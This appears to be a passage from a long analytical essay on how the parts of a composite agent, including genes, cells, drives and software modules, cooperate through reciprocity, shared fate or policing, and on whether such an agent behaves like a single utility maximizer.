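Suppose a part can pay a cost of 1 to create a benefit of 3.

Under reciprocity, the benefit goes to a partner, which helps in return in the next period only if it received help in this one. Helping is worthwhile if δ × benefit ≥ cost. Here 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. The partner must have some memory of whether it was helped and respond to it.

Under shared fate, the benefit goes to the whole, and each part gets a share regardless of how the parts treated one another before. A part gains by helping if its share of the benefit is more than what it gives up, whether or not it has memory or patience. If helping takes 1 unit from the part and gives 3 to the whole, the part's share must be more than 1/3. One of two equal parts gets back 1.5 and gains, while one of four gets back 0.75 and loses.

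Two changes would show which explanation is right:

- **Remove detection.** If the parts can't tell what others did, reciprocity ends, because a part that stops helping gets the same treatment as before. Shared fate continues.
- **Open a separate route to reproduction.** Suppose one of two equal parts could use the same resources to reproduce on its own, for a gain of 2. Helping then costs it 2 and returns only 1.5, so shared fate no longer supports cooperation. Reciprocity could survive, but only if δ is at least 2/3.

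Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers reciprocity mostly limited to the few species with advanced cognitive abilities. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* reports that he has similar doubts about partnerships between species, because reciprocity requires memory and the ability to recognise individuals, and it weakens when partners mix. This view may be too strict, since grim trigger between two fixed partners needs very little memory. But cooperation often has a simpler explanation than reciprocity. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* describes a plant and a root fungus that exchange resources. When one grows larger, it has more to give the other, and under some conditions this feedback keeps the exchange stable without either partner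 responding to cheating.

### A fair lottery among genes

Humans, like most animals, carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, passes on one chromosome from each pair. When meiosis is fair, each chromosome in a pair has a 50 percent chance of being passed on. This gives the genes a shared fate, because a gene can't gain at the expense of its counterpart on the other chromosome. It can spread only by increasing the number of offspring, which benefits the other genes too.

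*R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)* (Zanders and Malik, 2015) describes meiotic drivers, genes that get into more than half of the working eggs or sperm and can spread even if they harm the organism.

Suppose a gene changes a trait of its carrier, and as a result 75 percent of the carrier's offspring inherit the gene instead of 50 percent, but the number of offspring falls from 100 to 80. A suppressor gene on another chromosome can undo both effects, but it reduces the number of offspring by 5. The table shows how many offspring inherit each gene from a parent with one copy of it.

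| | Total offspring | Offspring with the distorting gene | Offspring with a given gene on another chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No distortion** | 100 | – | 50 |
| **Distortion** | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| **Distortion suppressed** | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

The distorting gene spreads because it reaches 60 offspring instead of the 50 it would reach without distorting. The suppressor spreads because it reaches 47.5 offspring instead of 40. Once suppressors are common, the distorting gene reaches 47.5 offspring instead of 50, so it declines.

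In 1971 Egbert Leigh argued that genomes should generally evolve to suppress distorters. A distorter harms almost every other gene in the body, so suppressors can arise at many places in the genome, and selection will favour them. He used the metaphor of a "parliament of genes" for this.

### When suppression evolves

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when a distorter and its suppressor spread. Let c be the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses because of the distorter, and let t be the distorter's transmission advantage, so that it reaches a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the offspring. The distorter spreads when rare if c < t(1 − c). For example, if c is 0.2 and t is 0.5, it spreads because 0.2 < 0.4. A suppressor spreads if the fraction of offspring its carrier loses because of it is smaller than c.

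Weak distorters therefore escape suppression, but selection tends to make them stronger. Suppose a distorter of strength k has a transmission advantage of k and reduces the body's offspring by a fraction k/2, while suppressing it reduces them by 0.1. When k is below 0.2, the distorter eliminates less than 10 percent of offspring, so suppressing it would do more harm than good. But a slightly stronger variant spreads whenever 1 − k/2 is greater than 1/2, which is true for every k below 1. Selection thus pushes the distorter's strength past 0.2, where suppressors can remove it.

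New distorters keep appearing, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, and suppression removes each distorter before the next one appears, the average is

k × (fraction of genes that gain from the distortion) / (fraction that lose).

Scott and West estimate that about 4 percent of genes in human females, those on the X chromosomes or outside the cell nucleus, would gain from producing more daughters. The average distortion would then be 0.04/0.96, or about 4 percent of full strength. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

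The suppressor gains in the same generation, through the extra offspring of the body it is in. This gain doesn't depend on the distorter causing less distortion later, so nothing here resembles a relational contract. Scott and West found similar results for suppressors that are always active, so suppression doesn't require detecting a distorter.

### Limits of the parliament

Sometimes the genes that suppress a distorter are a minority located near it. *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) compares these suppressors with suppressors on other chromosomes. A distorter harms genes on other chromosomes only by leaving the body with fewer or weaker offspring. It also directly harms a gene next to its rival, by displacing that gene from eggs or sperm.

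In a simplified genome with equally long chromosomes that never exchange segments, suppression of a driver is more likely to come from other chromosomes if the genome has more than 1 + 1/(2t) chromosomes in total. For a driver that reaches 60 percent of offspring, t is 0.2 and four chromosomes are enough. For one that reaches 51 percent, t is 0.02 and more than 26 are needed. Rivals on the matching chromosome may therefore matter more against a weak driver than genes elsewhere in the genome.

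*Ancient gene drives* discusses several drivers that have stayed at stable frequencies, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Veller's model shows how this can happen without suppression. If a driver is passed to 60 percent of offspring but individuals with two copies lose 40 percent of their fitness, it settles at a frequency of 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. A quarter of the population then has two copies, so average fitness is 10 percent lower than without the driver.

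Microbes that pass only from mother to offspring can gain by killing males. According to *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, researchers in the 1920s recorded populations of another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, with 20 females per male, and later surveys found the same pattern. Scott and West's argument also leaves out some drivers, such as Segregation Distorter in fruit flies, which disrupts the development of rival sperm without gaining anything from a change in the fly's traits.

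Hybrids provide a natural version of the second test, because they can inherit a selfish element without the matching suppressor. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that the element's effects, hidden in the parent population, may then reappear. Much of the harmony between genes therefore depends on blocking the ways some genes could spread independently of the rest.

### Do chromosomes cheat as menopause approaches?

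Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton proposed in 1981 that reciprocity operates even between chromosomes. They treated the two chromosomes of a pair as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with fair meiosis as mutual cooperation. As a woman approaches menopause, fewer rounds remain, so each chromosome benefits more from trying to force its way into the egg. Sometimes both might end up there, which could explain why Down syndrome, caused by an extra chromosome 21, is more common among the children of older mothers.

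The age effect is large. *Aging Predisposes Oocytes to Meiotic Nondisjunction* gives the risk that a pregnancy involves an extra chromosome as about 2 percent at age 25 and 35 percent at 42. But the conjecture has not fared well. Hurst (2022), in *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction*, recounts the main objections:

- Troy Day and Peter Taylor pointed out that menopause puts a fixed end to the game. Cooperation should therefore unravel backward from the last round, and chromosomes should cheat at every age.
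- Day and Taylor's own model did predict more errors with age, but it assumed that stronger drive makes mothers more likely to die.
- Michael Zwick and colleagues objected that this model could not explain why eggs also lose chromosomes, or why the rate of errors varies between families.

A chromosome in one egg cell would also have to respond to what its partner did in another, and no known mechanism allows this. *Trisomy* (1992) rejects the conjecture in its subtitle. The prevailing explanation is that human egg cells pause partway through meiosis for decades, during which the connections holding their chromosomes together deteriorate.

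Competition between chromosomes may still explain why such errors are so common in the first place. Hurst's proposal concerns centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that attach to the fibres pulling them apart:

1. The first division in egg formation sends one chromosome of each pair to the egg and the other to a polar body, a small cell with no future.
2. A centromere on its way to the polar body can sometimes detach and reattach to fibres leading to the egg.
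3. If both chromosomes then end up in the egg, the embryo usually dies. But the centromere would have been lost in the polar body anyway.
4. In mammals, an early death saves the mother time and resources that she can put into other offspring. The next one has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the centromere.

A centromere that causes fatal errors can therefore spread. This requires only a cue about which way the chromosome is moving, not memory of earlier rounds. The proposal fits the fact that, among vertebrates, only mammals have high rates of these errors, but Hurst presents it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

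### Cells with a single ancestor

Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation. A skin cell divides and dies, while the germ line (the cells that produce eggs and sperm) passes on the genes. *Multicellularity in animals* describes becoming a body cell as altruism towards closely related germ cells.

Because the body develops from a single fertilised egg, all its cells are copies of that egg, apart from new mutations, so a skin cell's genes gain the full benefit when the germ cells do well. If the skin cell gives up 1 so that the germ line gains 3, its genes have a net gain of 2. If the body had formed from several unrelated strains of cells, a cell would share fully only in the success of its own strain. With four equal strains, its share of the benefit would be 3/4, less than the 1 it gave up.

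Each new body also starts from a single cell. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) explain in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* that a selfish mutant may do well while other cells do the work. But if it gets into an egg, every cell in the next body carries the mutation, so there are no cooperative cells left to exploit.

When cells from different places gather into one body, some lineages can reproduce at the expense of others. Frank describes the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which about 100,000 cells come together when they stop feeding. Some form a stalk and die, while others on top become spores. Some strains contribute more than their share of spores and less than their share of stalk. Howe and colleagues point to sea squirt colonies that fuse, after which some cell lineages produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the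 shared body.

A comparison across species supports the importance of common ancestry. Obligate multicellularity, in which cells can reproduce only as part of the group, has evolved many times, but always in groups that form by cell division rather than by separate cells gathering.

### Setting the germ line aside

Many animals also separate the germ line from the body early in development. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does so after only four cell divisions. After this separation, a new mutation in a muscle or skin cell can spread within that body but can't reach the next generation.

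Leo Buss argued in 1987 that early separation of the germ line evolved to stop cell lineages from competing for a place in it. John Maynard Smith replied that because a body develops from one cell, its lineages are already so genetically similar that little competition remains.

Howe and colleagues tested both mechanisms using data from 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Species that set the germ line aside early had more cell types, even after accounting for body size. The pattern came mainly from animals. Species that always pass through a single-cell stage had neither more cells nor more cell types than species that can also reproduce by budding or splitting.

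This seems to favour Buss, but an early germ line might help for reasons unrelated to conflict. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* attributes the early germ line to selection against mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. It also notes that many organisms have remained stable without one, which is hard to explain if suppressing conflict was essential. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* reports a continuing dispute about how important conflict between related cells was when multicellular life began.

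### When policing pays

Parts that are less closely related may still cooperate if some of them suppress competition among the rest. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, calls this policing. In his model, r is a part's relatedness to its group, itself included, and c is the fitness a part loses for each unit of policing it does. Each part puts some effort, z, into competing for a larger share of the group's resources, which lowers the group's success to 1 − z.

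1. Without policing, z settles at 1 − r, because closer relatives restrain themselves more. The group's success is therefore r.
2. A part that starts a small amount of policing, a, loses a fraction ca of that success, or car.
3. Its relatives tend to police too, so policing in the group rises by ra on average. This suppresses competition of 1 − r and raises the group's success by ra(1 − r).
4. Policing spreads if ra(1 − r) > car, which simplifies to r < 1 − c.

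Policing spreads at a relatedness (r) of 1/2 if it reduces an individual's fitness by less than 1/2, but at an r of 0.99 the reduction must be less than 0.01. The cells of one body are so closely related that policing has little competition to suppress. Buss and Maynard Smith in effect disagreed about whether mutations lower r enough for policing to be worthwhile.

The reward for this kind of policing comes at once, through a more productive group, unlike the reward for keeping a relational contract.

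In another of Frank's models, cooperative parts take a loss c to expel selfish ones and get some of the reward in a second period, when their group is better. If K is the weight of the second period and d is what a part loses by cooperating, policing spreads when c < K(d − r)/(1 − d). With d at 0.5 and r at 0.1, c must be below 0.8K, so halving the weight of the second period halves the largest loss at which policing still spreads. The model combines features of reciprocity and shared fate. It requires selfish parts to be detected and a future in which the group benefits, but no part changes its behaviour in response to the threat of expulsion.

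### Cancer

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, treat cancer as cheating in a cooperative body. *Principles of cooperation across systems* summarises the five kinds of cooperation that cancer cells break:

- limiting their own division
- dying when they should
- doing their specialised work
- sharing resources
- maintaining the environment around them

A mutation that speeds up division gives a cell lineage a separate way to reproduce, but the lineage usually dies with its host because cancer cells rarely infect another body. Selection within the body still favours the mutation, because the faster-dividing cells outnumber their neighbours long before the host dies. Shared fate in the long run isn't enough to maintain cooperation if parts can multiply to the detriment of other parts in the meantime.

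Bodies have evolved defences against this. Frank describes Leonard Nunney's observation that mice and humans have roughly the same incidence of cancer, although humans have far more cells and live much longer. Nunney suggested that larger and longer-lived species evolve stricter controls on cell growth.

### Do tumour cells trade?

In 2006 Robert Axelrod, David Axelrod and Kenneth Pienta proposed that tumour cells cooperate with one another. A cell normally needs several mutations to become fully malignant. But one cell might produce a substance that promotes growth while its neighbour produces another that attracts blood vessels, and each could use what the other makes. The two cells could then thrive together before either had every mutation it needed.

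*The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) classes this cooperation as by-product mutualism, although it looks like trade. Each cell helps its neighbours as a side effect of helping itself. Suppose making a growth factor lowers a cell's fitness by 1 but adds 3 in total to the fitness of the cells nearby, including the producer. If the producer gets more than a third of that benefit, it gains by making the factor whatever its neighbours do.

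If it captures less, it faces the problem that *Cooperation between cancer cells* (Archetti, 2018) describes. Growth factors spread to neighbouring cells, so a cell that makes none can use its neighbours' and should multiply faster than they do.

Archetti (2021), in *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells*, tested this in cultures of several types of cancer. He disabled the gene for an essential growth factor in some cells and mixed them with cells that still produced it. The non-producers spread, and the whole population grew more slowly. This should not have happened if the producers had withheld the growth factor from non-producers. The experiment therefore counts against reciprocity in these cultures, though it doesn't rule out conditional responses in a real tumour, where cells have more varied neighbours.

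*The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* notes that cooperation does survive in real tumours, though its mechanisms are unclear according to *Sociobiology meets oncology*. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cells may leave uncooperative clusters and stay in cooperative ones. That would be a conditional response, but it requires no record of what any particular cell did. It also requires somewhere else to go, which hunger and thirst don't have because they are parts of one agent.

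### Which explanation fits a composite agent?

Organisms provide little support for the repeated-game account. The best-understood cases of cooperation among genes and cells depend on common descent, fair transmission and policing that brings an immediate benefit. None of them requires a part to cooperate now because another part will reward it later. Bodies show that an agent with many parts can hold together without relational contracts.

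Whether shared fate explains cooperation in other composite agents depends mainly on what shapes each part's behaviour. The genes that build hunger and those that build thirst reach the next generation through the same offspring. If evolution has fixed how the two drives share control, shared fate may explain their cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma between them never arises. If each drive instead learns during the animal's life, with its own relief as the reward, the drives have separate payoffs and would need reciprocity or an outside rule to cooperate, even though they die together.

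An engineer can choose between reciprocity and shared fate. Suppose two software modules play the game with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, and each module's reward is its own payoff plus w times the other's.

- If the other module yields, yielding brings 3 + 3w and grabbing brings 5. Yielding is at least as good if w is at least 2/3.
- If the other module grabs, yielding brings 5w and grabbing brings 1 + w. Yielding is at least as good if w is at least 1/4.

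When w is above 2/3, each module therefore yields whatever the other does, even without memory or concern for the future. A smaller w still lowers the δ that grim trigger needs. At w = 0.2, mutual yielding brings each module 3.6, grabbing while the other yields brings 5, and mutual grabbing brings each 1.2. Grim trigger then works if δ is at least (5 − 3.6)/(5 − 1.2), or about 0.37, compared with 1/2 when w is 0.

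The engineer can also run both tests on modules that already cooperate. If they stop cooperating after losing access to the record of past moves, they were relying on reciprocity. If they continue, the engineer can add a reward that benefits only one module, such as extra copies of that module whenever it controls the body. A small reward might change nothing, so the engineer would have to increase it gradually to find out how much separate gain the cooperation can withstand.

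## Does such an agent act like a single utility maximizer?

Parts with separate goals and a deal that holds might look from outside like one agent with one goal. A utility maximizer has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the option with the highest expected number. The argument that a composite agent will act like one has three premises:

1. Subagents that deal with each other indefinitely reach an efficient arrangement, meaning that no alternative would make one of them better off without making another worse off.
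2. Every efficient arrangement maximizes a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities.
3. The weights stay fixed.

If all this is true, the agent acts as if the weighted sum were its own utility function. Hunger and thirst fit this description when both always yield, because with equal weights the total payoff per period is 6 when both yield, 5 when only one grabs and 2 when both grab. An observer would see an animal that eats when food matters most and drinks when water matters most, and would have no reason to suspect two players.

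### Do the parts reach an efficient arrangement?

Repetition alone doesn't guarantee efficiency. Two drives that always grab are in equilibrium at any δ, but no choice of weights makes this behaviour optimal, because with weights that add up to 1, mutual yielding scores 3 and mutual grabbing scores 1. Drives with a better deal can also fall short. At δ = 0.4 they can take turns but can't keep yielding, so they share 5 per period instead of 6. If they rely on a noisy alarm, they sometimes fight although neither has cheated. In all these cases the agent passes up outcomes that both parts would prefer, which no maximizer of a weighted sum would do.

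Vetoes can also prevent efficiency. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argues that a market resembles the committee that keeps whichever pizza it already has. Trading makes some people richer and others poorer, and the market's later choices depend on who has the wealth. Two markets with the same prices can therefore hold different portfolios. The traders would never agree to move from one distribution of wealth to the other, so the market as a whole has no utility function that ranks the two distributions.

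Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the members of such a committee gain by signing a contract that turns them into a single maximizer. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John's utility** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **David's utility** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If refusing to swap two toppings in either direction meant that they had equal utility, all three would be equal. But both men would swap mushroom for pepperoni, so no utility function fits their choices.

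Suppose that each week John and David are equally likely to have mushroom with an offer to switch to anchovy, or anchovy with an offer to switch to pepperoni. Giving up both vetoes raises John's average from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. Their joint choices then follow a single ranking, with pepperoni first and mushroom last. When one offer is more common than the other, they can balance the gains by deciding at random which vetoes to give up.

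The essay assumes that the contract binds them. Without a court, John is tempted to use his veto when anchovy replaces mushroom, because he loses 1 that week by keeping his word. If a veto ends the agreement, he loses 0.5 in every later week. He therefore keeps his word only if 0.5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so his discount factor δ must be at least 2/3. The same is true of David. The parts can therefore reach a single ranking by contract, but only if both are patient enough to keep it.

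Selection might also favour such contracts. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition removes systems that outsiders can drain of resources, but gives systems no equally strong incentive to avoid choices that depend on their past. The other replies that they do have an incentive, because systems that make such choices miss out on gains.

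### Harsanyi's theorem and parts that disagree

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi links efficiency to a weighted sum. If the parts can choose among plans at random, the set of expected utilities they can reach has no dents in its edge. At any efficient point, a straight line can therefore touch the set without cutting through it, and its slope gives the weights.

For hunger and thirst, mutual yielding maximizes the weighted sum when hunger's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6 and thirst has the rest. Above 0.6, the sum is highest when hunger always grabs alone. At exactly 0.6, both outcomes and any mixture of them give the same sum.

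This result requires the parts to have the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when a machine acts for two people whose beliefs differ. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, presented the same analysis in terms of contracts and shared AI systems.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

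No fixed weights lead the robot to make this bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Above 2/3 it always gives Alice the whole cake, and below 1/3 it always gives it to Bob. Ties at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 don't produce the bet either, because one of the two people then expects at most 20.

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient plan must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. The machine also uses each person's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person.

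These shifts add up over time. Suppose a new cake arrives every day, and neither Alice nor Bob ever changes their mind about the odds. The robot then treats a green cake differently depending on what came before:

- If it is the first cake, the ratio is 1 to 9 and Bob gets all of it.
- If it follows one red cake, the ratio is back to 1 to 1 and they each get half.
- If it follows two red cakes, the ratio is 9 to 1 and Alice gets all of it.

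A single decision-maker could still behave this way. In their proof, Critch and Russell imagine someone who thinks a hidden coin toss decided whether Alice or Bob is correct about both how the world works and which goals are right. Each observation is evidence about how the coin landed, so it changes how much weight the person gives to Alice's and Bob's goals. Critch suggests that such a person might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. They maximize expected utility, but not a sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights.

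Whether this applies to parts of an agent depends on how they form beliefs. Two software modules that learn separate models of the world could disagree for a long time. But Critch assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and no longer treats them as evidence. If the modules instead learned from each other's predictions, they might come to agree, and their weights would then stop shifting.

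The bet also needs enforcement. Critch acknowledges that his rule ignores what the parties could get without a deal. After several red cakes, Bob gets nothing until green cakes catch up, so he may prefer to abandon the deal.

### Parts that discount differently

Differences in patience can make a group's preferences inconsistent even if its members agree about everything else. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give the example of Constantine, whose discount factor is 0.5 per day, and Patience, whose discount factor is 0.8. They share every reward and choose the option with the highest total value to them both.

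- Between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, they choose 10 today, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5.
- Between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, they choose to wait, because 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 is less than 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35.

Tomorrow, they will want the 10 after all. A trader could charge them a small fee today to swap the 10 for the 15, and another fee tomorrow to swap back. Neither would change their mind alone, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. If each had a veto, neither swap would happen.

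Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem affects every way of combining such preferences into a collective utility function that respects unanimous choices and doesn't just follow one member. They also found that maximizing the group's total produces hyperbolic discounting if the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t), which is the curve that produced the earlier reversals, with k = 1. So a person could discount hyperbolically because they have many drives that each discount exponentially at different rates, although the shape of the curve doesn't prove this.

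In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) point out that the theorem also assumes the group judges future plans the same way on every date. Without that assumption, the group can keep to its plans if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. After one day, Constantine's weight falls to 38 percent and Patience's rises to 62 percent, which is just enough for them to keep waiting for the 15. After ten days, Patience has 99 percent of the weight.

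Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights fixed and applying them to each member's lifetime utility, discounted from the first day. On that reading, the group has a single unchanging objective, but an observer who doesn't know when the group began can't predict its choices. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this literature, recommends representing a decision-maker by a sequence of utility functions instead of one.

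Constantine may not accept this solution for long. If he can act alone, he has little reason to respect a plan that gives his wishes a weight of 1 percent.

### Do the weights stay fixed?

Even parts with the same beliefs and patience may have to change the weights to keep each other in the deal. In the earlier insurance example with three kinds of surroundings and a δ of 0.85, hunger gets 47.4 of the 90 minutes in a balanced period if the surroundings last favoured hunger, but 42.6 if they last favoured thirst. The drives' power and the available divisions are the same in both cases, so fixed weights would lead to the same division.

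A defender of the single-maximizer view can reply that the weights may eventually settle. With only two kinds of surroundings, the drives could keep an equal split forever if δ was at least about 0.83. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray proved a related result: when a principal can commit to its current agreement but the agent can break it, every efficient sequence of self-enforcing agreements reaches the continuation that is best for the agent after a finite number of dates. Someone who observed the pair only after that might see no sign that their terms had ever changed.

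This reply is reasonable for patient parts in a stable environment. An agent might go through a period of inner conflict and then act consistently for the rest of its life. But that consistency depends on conditions that can change. If illness unexpectedly and permanently lowers both drives' δ from 0.9 to 0.776, the equal split fails and the division starts to vary with the surroundings. The drives still value their minutes as before, so a change in their goals can't explain the new behaviour.

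### Making the weights part of the state

An agent whose weights change can still follow a simple rule. Economists usually solve long-term decision problems with a Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into today's payoff and the value of the best continuation. This works when the best continuation depends only on the current state of the world.

Participation constraints cause trouble because they involve promises. Suppose hunger gives up minutes today in return for better terms tomorrow. Once hunger has given up the minutes, a planner who started afresh tomorrow with the original weights would cancel the better terms. Hunger would foresee this and refuse to give up anything today.

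Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, solved this problem by adding a record of past commitments to the state. For a deal between parts that might leave, the record consists of their current weights, and the method works roughly as follows:

1. Start the period with the weights from the previous one.
2. Find the plan that maximizes the weighted sum. If every part is willing to stay, leave the weights alone.
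3. If some part would leave, raise its weight just enough to keep it.
4. Use the new weights for this period and carry them into the next.

The increase in step 3 equals the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the weighted sum would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. As Marcet and Marimon (2009) explain in an earlier draft, the part then keeps its better terms for many periods, as in the insurance deals.

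At δ = 0.776, hunger and thirst might both start with a weight of 1. If the surroundings favour hunger, its weight rises to 1.25, so hunger gets 50 minutes and thirst gets 40. If they then favour thirst, thirst's weight rises to 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, and thirst gets 50 minutes. If they favour hunger again, hunger's weight rises to about 1.95. Neither weight ever falls, but their ratio swings back and forth, and only the ratio affects the division.

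The weights don't always determine how much each party is due. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, discuss a case where two parties divide a fixed amount and value every unit equally. Suppose the amount is 10 per period, δ is 0.9, and the second party will leave unless it can expect an average of 4. Once both have the same weight, every division gives the same weighted sum. An agent that followed the equation could therefore give everything to the first party in every period, always planning to give the second its share later.

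Marimon and Werner solve this by also recording how much value the agent has promised each party. When hunger's weight is exactly 0.6, mutual yielding and a lone grab by hunger tie, so hunger and thirst would need such a record.

### Is that one utility function?

In one sense, such an agent does have a single objective. From the start, it follows the plan with the highest weighted sum, using the starting weights, among the plans its parts are willing to keep. Given the weights, its later choices also follow a fixed rule. We could treat the weights as one more internal condition that affects what the agent wants, just as hunger makes food worth more to an animal.

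If utility can depend on the complete history, the claim that an agent maximizes utility risks becoming trivial. For any behaviour, we can assign a utility of 1 to the complete history it produces and 0 to every other history, and the behaviour then maximizes utility. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* worries that theorems about utility functions "prove too much" in this way, and that the argument for subagents may do the same.

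Wentworth replies that avoiding cycles is a serious restriction. Many possible systems would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, losing money and ending up where they started. This is a good answer when A, B and C are pizzas or cities. But Wentworth accounts for dependence on the past by splitting one state into several, such as New York reached from Philadelphia and New York reached from Washington. If we split states until each contains a complete history, no agent can return to an earlier state, so the restriction on cycles rules out nothing.

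The claim that an agent maximizes utility rules out some behavior only if we decide in advance what its utility can depend on. For hunger and thirst, we might let utility depend on the number of minutes each gets, their current needs and their surroundings, but not on how the deal has gone so far. An observer could then test the claim in several ways.

One test is to put the agent in the same situation after different histories, with balanced surroundings and equal needs. An agent with a fixed utility function should choose the same division each time, while one with changing weights should choose a division that depends on which drive the surroundings last favoured. A difference would count against a fixed utility function of the kind we allowed, but it would not be strong evidence of a deal between parts, because habit could also make an agent favour whichever drive it favoured last.

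A better test for a deal is to remove an option that the agent never uses. A utility maximizer should make the same choice without it. But a relational contract depends on what each part could do if the deal ended, even if it never ends, so removing an unused option can change what the agent chooses.

Suppose δ is 0.776 and there are two kinds of surroundings, each favouring one drive. The favoured drive could seize 60 minutes, but under their deal it takes 50 and leaves 40 for the other. Now suppose it can seize at most 55, which would leave 35. A single utility maximizer would keep choosing the division of 50 and 40, because it is still available. But a breakdown now harms the drives less, so they need a δ of at least 7/9, or about 0.778, to sustain any deal. Their δ is slightly too low, so the deal fails and the favoured drive takes 55 minutes, more than it took before the limit.

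Anyone who explains the result by saying the limit changed the agent's utility function should have to predict the new division before seeing it. The drives also need time to learn about the limit, because a habit formed before it could hide its effect.

If the parts might hold different beliefs, the observer can check whether a part gains influence by being right. Suppose two modules predict something that doesn't affect the available options, like the colour of the cake. If the more accurate module then gets more say over unrelated choices, the agent is not maximizing a fixed sum of the modules' utilities. But a single agent that was unsure which goals were right might behave the same way.

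These tests examine behaviour, and similar behaviour can come from different internal designs. Wentworth conjectures that evolution will rarely produce an agent that acts like a committee unless it contains one. A committee whose members must all agree doesn't cycle through the same options, even when evolution changes the members' goals, whereas a small change to another design could easily make it start cycling. But this argument assumes that every member has a veto. Hunger and thirst can each take control without the other's consent, so they can waste resources in a way that Wentworth's committee cannot.
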